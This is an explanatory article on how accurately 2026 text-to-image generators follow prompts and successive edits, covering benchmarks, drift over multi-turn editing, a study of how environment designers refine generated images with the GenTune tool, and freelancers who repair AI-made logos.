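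Another objection is that the saturation failure matters little in practice, because a slider in editing software changes saturation exactly and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Errors in number and position are harder to fix. To add four missing pitchers, or to move a bicycle to the bottom left and fill in the wall behind it, someone has to regenerate or repaint part of the picture.

The image generators in the study were also far from the strongest of 2026. The Decoder makes a similar complaint about the language models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. Larger language models were more controllable, but even the largest missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random answers. The study didn't compare image generators by size. The results of Yue and Vance suggest that newer generators can follow requests for higher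 numbers, although Qwen-Image still drew the exact number in only 21% of images for requests between 12 and 30. GenCtrl's figures are best read as results for four older models. Its software is free and needs only a model's outputs, so researchers can repeat the test on newer models.

### Compared with experiments on people

A participant's clumsy description could explain a poor result in the study by Vafa and colleagues, but not FLUX-s's failure on saturation, which might instead be due to the researchers' own wording.

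The test also distinguishes errors that a user can learn to correct from errors that practice won't fix. If a model regularly draws 12 pitchers when the prompt asks for 16, a user who wants 12 can ask for 16. If the result has no relation to the number requested, the user learns nothing by changing the number. Scores for similarity to a target picture, like those in the human experiments, can be equally low in both cases.

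However, a program that keeps sending the same sentence can't improvise. After a few grey pictures, a person would drop the percentage and type "vivid colours". The human experiments are a better guide to how much such changes help.

GenCtrl is also limited to properties that software can measure. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) want to build such measurement into generation, with a controller that monitors the model as it runs and corrects it. That could work for saturation, and perhaps for the number of bicycles. It would be much harder for a café owner who wants the picture to feel like the street outside at closing time, because nobody has a way to measure that feeling.

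## How accurately the generators of 2026 follow instructions and edits

The best generators of December 2026 get most short, plain requests right, and some can make ten edits in a row to one picture with few mistakes. They still fail often when a prompt combines many requirements, forbids something, or calls for an exact quantity or measurement.

### The classic misreadings

Suppose the café owner types "a red bicycle to the left of a white door, three flowerpots, no basket". A generator may make the door red, merge the bicycle with a flowerpot, put the door on the wrong side, draw five pots, or add a basket. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) calls the red door "attribute leakage" and the merged object "object fusion", and treats both as failures to attach each attribute to its own object.

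The text encoder is part of the cause. Stable Diffusion and many later generators use CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions. CLIP can usually match a caption about a red bicycle and a white door just by identifying the two colours and the two objects, because few other pictures in the training data show the same objects with the colours swapped. Its training therefore does little to teach it which colour belongs to which object. It also learns little about negation, because people caption what a picture contains, so the word "basket" nearly always comes with a picture of a basket. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which CLIP-type models performed near chance on captions containing negation.

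Even when a model encodes the prompt well, its image may not follow it. Yue and Vance found that the encoded prompt in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium contains large numbers in the right order, but the model's pictures stop matching them soon after ten. Neither amplifying the number's signal nor fine-tuning the model on pictures of counted crowds gave the signal a clear direction. When generation started from a noisy picture of a grid with the right number of objects, people counted the requested number in 59% of images, compared with 4% when the number was only in the prompt. The model can therefore draw twenty desks when it is given a layout with room for them, but it can't produce that layout from the word "twenty". This is the kind of steerability gap that Vafa and colleagues described.

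The two models that followed large numbers best, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image, both use a language model to encode the prompt. They are also newer in other respects, so the encoder may not be the reason.

### Forbidding something

Elfatairy and colleagues tested negation with pairs of prompts that differ only in the negation, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Both prompts require a cup, so a model can't pass by leaving it out. They made 211,200 images with eleven openly available model set-ups and checked them with software that agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

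Accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% for the positive prompts to 31.3% for the negated ones. A model that ignored the colour in the prompt and chose evenly among the benchmark's ten colours would have avoided the forbidden one 90% of the time. Naming the colour evidently makes the model use it, as in Midjourney's warning about "no cake" prompts. For 41.5% of the failed statements across the whole benchmark, the image showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden.

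Adding a "not" to the prompt barely changed accuracy on whether objects were near or far apart (45.8% without it, 43.2% with it), but the models were already poor at this without the "not".

Replacing the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, with one trained to understand negation raised the model's overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The test included no commercial models, and the best of those may do better. Until someone tests them, the café owner should probably describe what should be there ("bare handlebars") and not mention the basket.

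### Scores by category

For several years, researchers measured these skills with GenEval, a 2023 benchmark of 553 prompts that combine named objects, quantities, colours and positions. It no longer distinguishes between good models. *EPIC* (2026) reports that one system reached 90.0%, and that an audit disagreed with GenEval's automatic checker in every category. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) includes GenEval only "for historical continuity", because the benchmark's rankings can differ a good deal from people's preferences. According to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), GenEval's successor, GenEval2, has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each.

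*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports scores on the T2I-CoReBench benchmark for two leading models of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 86.4 for lettering and 84.1 for including several objects, but 75.9 for giving objects several attributes and 72.7 for depicting relations between them. Google's first Nano Banana model had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses.

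Scores fall again on harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (October 2026) tests text, quantities, spatial reasoning, physical consistency and other skills with prompts designed to be at the limit of what current models can do. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking. Its strict scores ranged from 10.5 to 41.5 by category. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 was on a par with Nano Banana 2, which scored 12.4 and 25.4. A system the researchers built on top of GPT-Image-2.5 did much better than the model alone on text but only slightly better on spatial and 3D reasoning, so instructions about position, such as "to the left of the door", may remain unreliable for longer than lettering.

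These scores don't mean that three-quarters of ordinary requests fail. Models have also improved quickly on the same prompts. The original Nano Banana, released in August 2025, scored 5.5 under strict marking, and Nano Banana Pro came out three months later.

### Why one edit can disturb the rest

A creator with a nearly right picture usually wants to change it rather than start again. In a photo editor, repainting a bicycle leaves the pixels of the wall behind it untouched. Most AI editors work differently. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Swift-Image, whose diffusion network generates a complete new picture from noise, guided by the original and the request.

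The network has learned to make the wall in the edited image look like the wall in the original, but nothing forces it to copy the wall exactly. *Agent Banana* (2026) reports that the model regenerates supposedly unedited regions with each edit, and that these regions gradually shift towards textures the model tends to produce, even when each result looks realistic.

Small risks of this kind add up. In the earlier example, two edits could repair a picture with two of its ten details wrong, as long as each edit left everything else alone. Suppose instead that an edit disturbs each of the nine other details with probability 0.02. The chance that it breaks at least one is

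$1 - 0.98^9 \approx 0.17$

The owner's first repair puts eight good details at risk and the second puts nine at risk, so the chance that all ten come out right is $0.98^{17}$, or about 71%, compared with 11% for a fresh image. A third edit will often fix whatever broke. On average, each edit repairs one detail and breaks at most 0.18 others. If the chance of disturbing a detail rose from 2% to one in nine, an edit to a nearly finished picture would break as many details as it repaired, on average, and the owner could go on editing indefinitely.

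As before, the details may not be independent, because a slight yellowing of the whole picture could spoil the whitewash, the sky and the colour of the bicycle at once.

### Three editing benchmarks

Three large benchmarks from 2026 cover different kinds of edit. In May, *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) introduced tasks ranging from replacing a background to finding the shortest path through a diagram. In August, *MIEScore* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested edits that combine two or more source pictures, such as putting a person from one photograph into the setting of another. In October, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RISEBench++, in which a model has to work out the result of each instruction, for example what an object will look like after a chemical reaction.

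| | *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* | Xu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 2,388 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds of task | 36 | 16 | 65 |
| Models or systems | 29 | 12 | 58 |
| Judge | AI model | 15 people per image | AI models |
| Best model | Nano Banana Pro, 3.99 out of 5 | GPT-Image-2 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, 56.6% |
| Weakest area | Visual reasoning | Story generation, background transfer, text replacement | Logical reasoning |

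GPT-Image-2 is the developer version of ChatGPT Images 2.0. Sunburst is the slower and more precise of the two developer models OpenAI released with Images 2.5.

In the May benchmark, Nano Banana Pro, the best commercial model tested, scored 4.76 out of 5 for following instructions on general edits, and the best open model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, scored 4.61. On visual reasoning they scored 3.61 and 1.26, so most of the difference in their overall scores comes from harder tasks. The benchmark didn't include any of OpenAI's models.

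GPT-Image-2 came first in Xu and colleagues' ranking, the only one of the three main rankings based on human ratings, for visual quality, following instructions and preserving the attributes of the source pictures. But they rescaled each person's ratings around that person's own average, so the results rank the models but don't show how often an edit succeeded. Text replacement scored low because models had trouble keeping the original typeface, which would matter to a café owner correcting one price on a menu.

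Yang and colleagues count a case as solved only if the model gets full marks for making the requested change, preserving the rest of the image, and producing a plausible result. Sunburst solved 56.6% of the cases and Nano Banana Pro 54.6%, a difference too small to mean much with 1,000 cases. Alibaba's newer Qwen-Image-3.0 solved 44.9%, and the best model with downloadable weights solved only 23.0%. Sunburst solved 72% of the counterfactual cases, which required depicting or correcting something impossible, but 27% of the logical ones, which include puzzles and path-finding.

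Most leading models did well on preservation and plausibility, and lost marks mainly because they failed to infer what the result should be. Moving the bicycle a little to the left doesn't require that kind of reasoning, so 56.6% probably underestimates how often ordinary edits succeed.

*Beyond Plausibility* (2026) tested image generators on precise changes to charts, slides, web pages and vector graphics, where software can check the result. GPT-Image-2 scored highest with 47.1, less than half of the attainable score. It recoloured shapes well but was poor at setting the radius of a rounded corner. Most of the open models preserved the rest of the picture well but failed to make the requested change. A model can score well on preservation by changing almost nothing, so a preservation score means little without the score for the edit.

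The AI judges are also open to doubt, especially on preservation. The second half of the May benchmark tests them on 2,251 pairs of edited pictures for which human experts agreed unanimously on the better one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge overall, scored 0.83 out of 1 at identifying which picture followed the instruction, but 0.60 at identifying which one kept the rest of the picture consistent. The pairs were meant to be difficult, and averages over many cases are more reliable than single verdicts. Still, AI judges seem less reliable at noticing unrequested changes than at noticing whether the requested change was made.

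### Eight or ten edits in a row

In multi-turn editing, each instruction applies to the result of the previous one, and unrequested changes can build up. This is called drift. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 measure it over long sequences of edits.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny, 2026) tested models on 100 sessions of ten edits each. In each session, six edits changed particular objects and four changed the whole picture, for example its style or lighting. GPT-4o judged whether each edit followed its instruction and stayed consistent with the previous picture. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of eight edits. Its judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, scored every result from 0 to 10 against the original picture and all the instructions so far. If a score fell below 6, every later score in that sequence became 0.

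| Model | Zhao and colleagues: all ten edits right | Chen and colleagues: consistency after one edit | Chen and colleagues: consistency after eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 96% | 8.72 | 5.81 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 91% | 9.79 | 7.51 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3% | 9.43 | 5.56 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 1% | not tested | not tested |

The commercial models have improved a lot. GPT-Image-1, from 2025, almost never got through ten edits without an error, and in 69% of its sessions the picture was badly degraded by the end. Such severe degradation never happened with GPT-Image-2 or Nano Banana Pro.

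But the two tests give conflicting results on how good the best models now are. One explanation is that their judges compare different pictures. If a wall gets slightly yellower with each of ten edits, a judge who compares each picture only with the one before may pass all ten. Comparing them with the original would reveal the change. That is closer to how the creator sees the result, since they want the wall they approved at the start.

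Chen and colleagues score failed sequences as zero, which explains some, but not all, of the fall in the models' scores. At the eighth edit, GPT-Image-2 averaged 7.11 for following instructions. No score can exceed 10, so at least 71% of its sequences were still running. Its consistency score averaged 5.81 across all sequences, so those still running averaged at most $5.81/0.711$, or about 8.2, compared with 8.72 for all sequences after the first edit. By the same reasoning, Nano Banana Pro fell from 9.79 to 8.5 or less. Measures of image quality hardly changed for either model. The pictures stay sharp and clean while their content slowly changes, so the drift is easy to miss.

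The conflicting results for Qwen-Image-Edit are harder to explain. It nearly equals GPT-Image-2 in one test and fails almost completely in the other. The tests use different edits, source pictures, judges and pass marks, and nobody has run them in a way that would separate the effects of these differences. Any single figure for "multi-turn consistency" therefore calls for considerable caution.

### Why drift speeds up

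Qwen-Image-Edit got the first three edits right in 98% of the sessions run by Zhao and colleagues, but that share fell to 43% after five edits, 8% after eight and 3% after ten. Later edits were much riskier than earlier ones, since at the error rate of the first three edits the share would still have been about 93% after ten.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this drift to training. Developers train an editor on clean source pictures, but from the second edit on it works from its own output, which contains small errors unlike anything in its training data. It then makes larger errors, which carry into the next edit. Repeatedly telling a model to "make everything unchanged" is enough to cause drift. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) shows a 15-step sequence with FLUX.2 Klein in which ten of the instructions are only to keep the picture as it is. An animal's fur loses its fine texture,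 and the colours shift strongly. *MT Forcing* (2026) shows oversaturated light, harsh textures and exaggerated contrast by the eighth edit.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit on its own flawed output, which raised its success over ten edits from 3% to 44% and cut the share of sessions with visible collapse from 55% to 2%. A simpler remedy is to paste back the old pixels wherever an edit has hardly changed them. On a separate benchmark of five mostly local edits, this raised success from 24% to 49%, almost as much as the new training did (51%). Over the ten-edit sessions it reached only 13%, because an edit that relights the whole scene leaves no old pixels worth restoring.

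Dorfman and colleagues use a second model as a teacher, which always works from the clean original and receives all the instructions so far as one combined request. A user can try the same by going back to the first picture and asking for everything at once, but combined requests are harder to follow. In the May benchmark, Qwen-Image-Edit's instruction score fell from 4.61 on general edits to 2.80 on complex ones, while Nano Banana Pro's fell only from 4.76 to 4.28. Although the strong commercial models need this method least, it probably works best with them.

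### OpenAI's statements about Images 2.5

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026, it promised edits that leave the rest of the picture unchanged. It also said that in long conversations each edit builds on the last "without degrading image quality over time". The announcement illustrates both claims with videos but gives no figures for either.

The statement about image quality is plausible because it was already largely true of the previous model, GPT-Image-2. That model showed no visual collapse in ten edits, and in tests by Chen and colleagues its quality score was 4.22 out of 5 after one edit and 4.17 after eight. The harder problem is that content can change while quality stays high, and neither of the long-sequence benchmarks includes Images 2.5.

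The best independent evidence, from Yang and colleagues, differs between the two developer models, Sunburst and Flare. Sunburst had the highest score of all for preserving appearance. It solved 39% of the 100 cases with three to five successive instructions, while GPT-Image-2 solved 21%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Flare, the faster model, solved 20% of those cases, and its overall accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 47.8% for GPT-Image-2. OpenAI calls Flare "the default choice for most applications" and says it brings the same improvements in editing.

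Sunburst seems better than its predecessor at sequences of edits, while Flare showed no improvement in this test. The evidence is indirect, because a model that carefully preserves the picture still fails these cases if it gets the chemistry or the puzzle wrong. Flare could therefore be better than GPT-Image-2 at leaving a background unchanged and still score no higher.

### Whether a high score means the creator got what they wanted

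Benchmarks can only score an image against the instruction as written. In *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), an AI model first turns the instruction and source pictures into a checklist, and a judge then deducts marks item by item. For example, one instruction is to turn a pair of boots and an ornament into silver metal. A model that changes only the boots loses marks. A model that turns both into bright chrome could get full marks, even if the creator wanted old, tarnished silver and would have to edit the image again.

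The benchmark's instructions are also clearer than most people's. Zhao and colleagues kept only edits that were visible, feasible and unambiguous, which is sensible because otherwise nobody could judge whether the model had succeeded. But this excludes requests from creators who haven't decided what they want or can't find the words for it, such as "Make it feel more like closing time". A high score is therefore good evidence that a model will carry out a clear request, but little evidence of how many requests a person will need to get the picture right.

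Preservation scores measure intention more closely than instruction scores do. When the café owner approves a picture, the owner also accepts dozens of details that no prompt mentioned, such as the tilt of the handlebars and the shade of the plaster. Keeping those details during an edit meets wishes the owner never had to express. The owner sees a missed instruction at once and can go back a step, but may not notice an unrequested change to the plaster until three edits later, when going back means losing the good changes made since.

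## How environment designers in game and animation studios correct generated images

Environment designers create the places where games, films and television series are set, such as a street, a temple or the inside of a spaceship. They work with an art director, mostly before production begins, and usually hand over a picture that modelling and visual-effects teams use as a blueprint. A small or highly stylised production may instead put the picture straight into the finished scene. An unrequested change to a wall therefore matters more to these designers than to the café owner, because a director or client may already have approved that wall.

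In *GenTune*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how environment designers correct generated images and built a tool to help them. They ran a formative study of ten designers' existing habits, a controlled test of the tool with 20 designers, and a three-day trial in two studios. Many people took part in more than one study, so there were only 22 participants in all.

### From the prompt to Photoshop

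The formative study included five professionals from games and animation, with three to eight years' experience, and five design students who had used image generators intensively for at least six months. The researchers interviewed them and watched each one spend half an hour designing a medieval Chinese science centre. Participants chose their own tools, mainly Midjourney, ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion, but worked in much the same way.

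Designers type a short idea, and a language model expands it into a long prompt. This is especially useful for places nobody has photographed. Designers then correct the composition, lighting and style of the whole generated image before moving on to individual objects. They usually edit the prompt first, then try inpainting on particular regions, and finish by hand.

**Editing the prompt.** Designers have trouble editing an expanded prompt because they didn't write it. One participant often had to search for a long time to find the passage to change. Another changed a passage, looked at the new image, and wondered whether it had been the right one. Asking the language model to make the change saves the searching, but participants found that it still misunderstood them. Some objects in the image also don't correspond to any passage, because the generator added them to fill in something the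 prompt left open. Expanding the prompt therefore saves designers work on the first image, but they have to do some of that work when they revise it.

A new prompt can also move the buildings. To keep the structure fixed, some designers tried ComfyUI, a program in which users connect the stages of image generation themselves and can make a new image follow the outlines or depth of an old one. One professional found that the textures went wrong even when the structure stayed the same. Another said "I'm an artist, not an engineer" and objected to having to use the program at all.

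Inpainting regenerates one region of an image and leaves the rest unchanged, but the new part has to fit its surroundings. Participants got regions with the wrong lighting, style or proportions, and objects from the wrong historical period. The prompt for a region typically describes only the new object, so the model has to infer the direction of the light and the historical period from the surrounding pixels. One student would rather have started again because the materials were so wrong.

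A designer who paints a scene digitally normally keeps the sky, buildings and figures on separate layers, and can move a tower without touching the sky. The generated images these designers received had only one layer, so moving a tower left a hole where nothing had been painted behind it. One of the animation professionals said it was faster to repaint such an area from scratch.

### When designers repaint and when they start again

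One game designer said that when a client has seen an image, she and her colleagues usually go straight to Photoshop to revise it because that is faster. But she also said that manual editing takes too long when many similar things need changing. Suppose a night market has 60 paper lanterns and the director wants glass ones. Repainting them by hand takes roughly 60 times as long as repainting one. A new prompt can replace them all at once, but it may also move the stalls. That may be unacceptable if someone has approved the layout, but otherwise it hardly matters. Another game designer said during the later test that clients often want everything else to stay "100% consistent".

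Clients now also expect faster work. An animation professional said that clients think generative AI is powerful and "expect high-quality revisions daily, not every few days like before". Generating a picture now takes seconds, but the designers said that the output still needed a lot of manual work to match what the client wanted, and the new deadlines don't seem to allow time for that work.

Those interviews cover only a handful of people, but the worry is common. Adobe's *AI helps creative pros meet growing demand* (2026) reports a survey of American marketers and creative professionals in which 72% of the creatives were concerned that timelines would become impossibly fast. In Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier*, a game concept artist describes a related problem: executives have grown so used to polished AI images that they struggle to imagine what a sketch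 will become, and implicitly demand "a final product". If so, a designer may have to correct the light and materials in an image before the director has decided whether to keep the idea.

How much correction an image needs also depends on what it is for. *AnimAgents* (2025) reports that two animation directors reached quite different conclusions after trying the system of the same name, which uses AI agents to plan animations. One saw it as a good fit for product animation on short deadlines, where rough storyboards are enough for a conversation with the client even if some frames are unusable. The other, considering original series with a distinctive style, called AI "at best a bonus reference, not a production asset". *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), which combines the findings of many interview studies, concludes that expert correction is the norm in production. It adds, more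 tentatively, that 3D work needs it most.

### Linking a part of the picture to its words

Wang and colleagues designed GenTune mainly to solve the first of these problems, that of finding the right words in a prompt someone else has written. It works like this:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, expands the designer's idea into a prompt with six headings: theme, art style, content, lighting, colour and shot angle. It then extracts short labels from the content section, such as "vintage cars".
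2. The designer clicks on an object in the picture, and a segmentation model finds its outline.
3. The system darkens everything around the object and uses CLIP to score how well each label describes the bright part. It displays the best match along with the passage that the label came from, and the designer can switch to one of the next best.
4. The designer says what to change, in words or with a reference picture. The language model rewrites only the relevant passage, and the generator makes the whole picture again with the same seed.

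The starting noise and most of the prompt stay the same, so most of the scene tends to come out similar. In one example, a designer selected the vintage cars in a 1930s street and asked for a tram. The new picture had a tram and the overhead wires it needs. Inpainting only the cars would have left no room for the wires.

If the designer wants a more local change, GenTune can inpaint the selected region instead. The language model bases the region's prompt on the original prompt so that it includes the style and setting. Each request produces four candidates, and the designer can ask for two from each method to compare them.

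Wang and colleagues call these prompts "traceable", which slightly overstates what GenTune does. It compares the object with the available labels and picks the one that resembles it most, without checking which words led the generator to produce the tram. This works well for a dragon, but less well for a laboratory full of bottles and specimens, where one designer found every suggested label plausible and couldn't tell which was right. If the generator has added an object that isn't in the prompt, there is no correct label. This was one of the problems that participants in the formative study had no good way to solve, and GenTune addresses it mainly through inpainting.

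Keeping the seed does not guarantee that an edit will leave the rest of the picture unchanged. A designer who wanted to replace one blackboard with a painting lost every blackboard in the room because they all shared a label. Another added a straw rope to a Shinto shrine, and the gate disappeared. A third lost a building they had liked.

Because of these failures, the order of corrections matters. An inpainted repair exists only in the pixels of one image. If the designer later edits the prompt, the generator starts again from noise and the repair is lost. GenTune writes a new prompt that mentions the repaired object, but the generator then draws its own version of it. Designers therefore learned to make large changes first and inpaint last. One designer edited the prompt to make a whole forest of mushrooms sinister, then inpainted a single mushroom to change its colour. This order fails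 when a client asks for a different time of day after the small repairs are finished. The designer can go back to a saved version, but still has to redo the repairs.

### The test with 20 designers

Fifteen professionals, with one to 21 years' experience, and five students each used GenTune and a baseline version of it, on different pictures and in an order that the researchers varied. The baseline had a similar interface, showed the same long prompt, and let people edit by talking to a language model or by ordinary inpainting, but it lacked the labels and the edits based on them.

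The pictures were a Neo-Babylonian hanging garden and a floating Himalayan monastery. Participants had to make one change to the whole scene and three local changes in each picture, following instructions written like a client's. They had up to two tries per change and chose among four candidates each time. Afterwards they rated the version they had used on scales from 1 to 7.

GenTune scored 1.2 points higher on how effectively it let people refine the image (p = 0.002). It also scored higher on the other main ratings: understanding how the prompt related to the image (p = 0.003), quality of the result (p = 0.003), sense of control (p = 0.003) and overall satisfaction (p = 0.001).

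The researchers give no standardised effect sizes, but the p-values allow a rough one. For a two-sided test, p = 0.002 corresponds to a z-score of about 3.1, and a common measure of effect size divides that by the square root of the number of pairs:

$r = 3.1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.69$

By convention, a value above 0.5 is large. This means most participants preferred GenTune and few preferred the baseline. It doesn't show how much better the pictures were, because only the participants judged them.

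The paper also gives average times and numbers of tries, though without significance tests:

| | Baseline | GenTune |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the four changes | 12.50 | 9.23 |
| Tries for the four changes | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes per try | 1.84 | 1.74 |

Each try took almost the same time with both tools, so most of the 26% saving in time seems to come from needing fewer tries. If designers made at least one try at each change, the averages imply that they made a second try for 70% of changes with the baseline and about a third of changes with GenTune. The difference could be larger without the limit of two tries, which stopped people who would have needed a third try. One designer using the baseline reached the limit on every change and still failed at two of them.

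There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew which version was new, and nine had described their problems to the same researchers in the formative study, so some may have wanted it to work. The task also required participants to find the relevant passage of the prompt before each change. GenTune does this for them, but a designer at work could skip it and go straight to inpainting. The baseline lacked both the labels and the specially written edits, so the test can't show how much each contributed. A language model that carefully rewrites one passage and keeps the seed might achieve most of the benefit without labels.

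Designers may have slightly preferred inpainting for local changes. Wang and colleagues report that people used prompt edits for 47 of 80 changes and inpainting for 33, and attribute this to the better quality and consistency of prompt edits. But 80 is exactly 20 people times four changes, and one of the four was a change to the whole picture, for which inpainting a region makes little sense. If those 20 are among the 47, people chose inpainting for 33 of the 60 local changes. Many designers praised the coherence of the prompt edits, but they still used inpainting, which leaves the rest of the picture alone.

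In a second task, the 20 designers used GenTune to recreate two or three of their own recent projects and compared it with their usual way of working. 90% preferred GenTune for refining images, and 85% found it more controllable. This task was closer to real work than the Babylonian garden task, but the designers had already solved these problems, which presumably made the second attempt easier.

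### Three days in two studios

Three designers then used GenTune on commercial projects for three days. One works for a game studio, and two work for a visual-effects studio that serves film and television. Each had three or four years of experience and agreed to use no other generative tool during the trial.

The designers completed five environments in 2, 7, 7, 9 and 12 rounds. Each round produces four images, so they generated 148 in total, or about 30 per environment. They were trained for this work and had a better tool than most, but they still discarded nearly all of the images.

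The nine-round project was a film scene that combined Vietnamese rice fields with futuristic technology. The client chose one of the first images and asked the designer to replace the futuristic buildings with traditional ones and a person with a giant armoured robot. The robot alone took more than 20 images. The generator could draw a robot, but adding one through the prompt kept changing the layout, which the client had already approved.

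Even so, this designer finished in two hours a job they had expected to take eight. The designer also got through three rounds of changes with the director in half a day, where the studio would normally have held several meetings. A colleague reported going back and forth to Photoshop less often. These results are encouraging but anecdotal, because the eight hours were an estimate and the trial had no comparison group. Better evidence is that both studios kept using GenTune after the trial and had made more than 40 environments with it by the time the paper appeared.

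All this happened with the tools of 2024 and early 2025. GenTune used Flux 1.1 Pro Ultra. When the researchers asked ChatGPT's March 2025 image editor to add prayer flags to some towers, it lost much of the architectural detail. The best editors have improved a lot since then, so designers today probably see fewer vanished gates and wrong materials. But they still see drift, which a client who insists on an identical layout will notice.

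### Whether people blame the prompt or the model

Designers choose whether to reword a failed request or give up and paint based on what they think went wrong. Liu and colleagues studied how people explain such failures, with sessions between summer 2024 and summer 2025, and published the study in 2026. They interviewed eight artists and hobbyists, surveyed 159, and then observed 17 more closely, 11 of them visual artists.

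The 17 participants did four short tasks with an online generator. Two tasks started from text, one started from a sketch, and one transferred a style from one picture to another. For half of the tasks they had a comic-style tutorial about how image generators work, and for the other half they experimented on their own. They talked aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

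When a picture fell short, participants tended to blame their prompt. "It's all about the prompt", said one, adding that the AI had tried its best. The paper names three people who reasoned this way but gives no count for the whole group, so it's unclear how common this was. Blaming the prompt does fit with how participants thought the technology works. Ten of the 17 believed that a generator either searches for and combines pictures from the internet or retrieves them from an existing collection. People who think of a generator as a search engine will naturally assume that a bad result means they worded their query badly.

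The tutorial changed some of these explanations. One participant had asked the generator to zoom in, but it hadn't. Before the tutorial, she believed that a more detailed prompt would produce a more detailed picture. Afterwards, she suggested that the model had prioritized other words. Average satisfaction was also higher with the tutorial (3.91 out of 5, against 3.36 without), but Liu and colleagues treat the ratings only as background. Such ratings can be unreliable. One man rated himself "not confused" after a task in which his first few attempts to generate a cat produced pictures without one, but admitted in the interview that it had been a little confusing. The results of the GenTune test are based mostly on ratings of this kind.

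Some of the designers in GenTune's formative study were readier to blame the software than the people Liu and colleagues observed. One felt that the description had been exact and "the AI still doesn't understand". They had used these tools more than many of Liu's participants, which may explain the difference, but the groups were so small that it could also be chance. Neither study checked whether the software was at fault.

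GenTune's labels offer a partial check on whether the prompt's wording is at fault. If a designer finds the right passage, changes it to describe exactly what the client wants, and still gets the wrong picture after several tries, the wording is probably not the problem, and it makes sense to edit the image in Photoshop instead.

### How much working time goes into correction

There seems to be no published measurement of how much of their working time studio designers spend on refinement and post-editing. The closest figure comes from a single illustrator. In *Beyond Generation*, Kawa (2026) logged the hours spent on a picture book with 15 illustrations, made with Midjourney and about 200 of Kawa's earlier works as style references. The book took 320.4 hours, of which 235.3 (73%, or almost 16 hours per illustration) went into "Completion", the retouching and correcting of generated pictures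 by hand.

| Work done by hand | Hours |
|---|---|
| Making the style consistent across pages | 72 |
| Repairing continuity between scenes | 61 |
| Adjusting faces and expressions | 44 |
| Lighting and atmosphere | 28 |
| Backgrounds and props | 18 |
| Removing artefacts and evening out texture | 12 |

Only 12 hours went into fixing the defects that people usually associate with AI images. More than half of the total time went into making 15 pictures consistent with one another, a problem that a test of single images would miss. Studio designers who draw several views of one place presumably face it too.

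Finishing took 73% of the time on the AI-assisted book, but the book still took far less time than an earlier one that Kawa drew by hand. The hand-drawn book took 2,162.8 hours, of which the same finishing stage took 603.3, or 28%. With AI, the hours of finishing fell by 61% and the hours for the rest of the work fell by about 95%, so finishing became a much larger share of the total. Kawa also objects to calling all of it correction, since much of it was the ordinary artistic work of adding mood and detail. These figures come from one person's log of two different books, and Kawa was both the illustrator and the researcher.

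Surveys cover far more people, but their questions are vaguer. In the March 2026 survey by Adobe, which sells image-generation software, creative professionals said they spent an average of 19 hours a week working with AI. Most needed 10 to 20 minutes to get an output they wanted, and 70% needed between three and ten prompts. The survey doesn't separate generating from correcting. Of those surveyed, 51% had at some point used AI-generated content with no final edits.

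In Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026), by contrast, 57% of the creators surveyed said their AI outputs typically need moderate or extensive editing. Both figures can be true because someone who usually edits heavily may still have skipped editing once. But the Adobe survey covers people who earn money by publishing online and excludes full-time employees of the traditional creative industries. Both surveys include video and other media as well as still images.

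Controlled trials could provide better evidence, but the existing ones measure other things. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), for example, timed whole tasks in app screen design and found no significant overall time saving for professional designers. The diaries from the GenTune trial came closer, because the designers recorded each element they selected and each instruction they gave while working for real clients. The published results give the number of rounds for each environment, but not the hours of painting that followed.

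## Freelancers paid to repair AI-generated images

Studio designers can usually paint over a generator's mistakes, but a small business that makes its own logo with AI often has nobody who can, so it takes the result to a freelancer. On 31 August 2025, NBC News reported on people who do these repairs, including Lisa Carstens, a freelance graphic designer in Spain.

According to TechSpot, which summarised the report, the logos that clients bring to Carstens often have jagged lines and unreadable lettering, and look pixelated when enlarged. Some clients know that AI isn't perfect, but others arrive angry "because they didn't manage to get it done themselves with AI", and she tries not to make them feel like idiots.

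Sometimes the design needs only a few small changes, but at other times Carstens has to redraw the whole logo by hand. Al-Sibai writes in *Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched* that these redraws have to stay true to the AI version and often take longer than a new design would.

A designer who starts afresh can choose shapes that are easy to draw cleanly, but one who redraws an AI logo has to work out what each accidental bump was meant to be, and keep it if the client likes it. Carstens is in much the same position as the participants in the study by Vafa and colleagues, who had to match a fixed picture in which every visible difference counted.

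### Why a logo needs curves

A café's logo might be 5 centimetres wide on the menu and 2 metres wide above the door. If the generator returns an image 1,024 pixels wide, each pixel on the menu is about 0.05 millimetres wide, too small to see. On the sign, each pixel is about 2 millimetres wide, and anyone standing at the door can see the steps along a curved edge.

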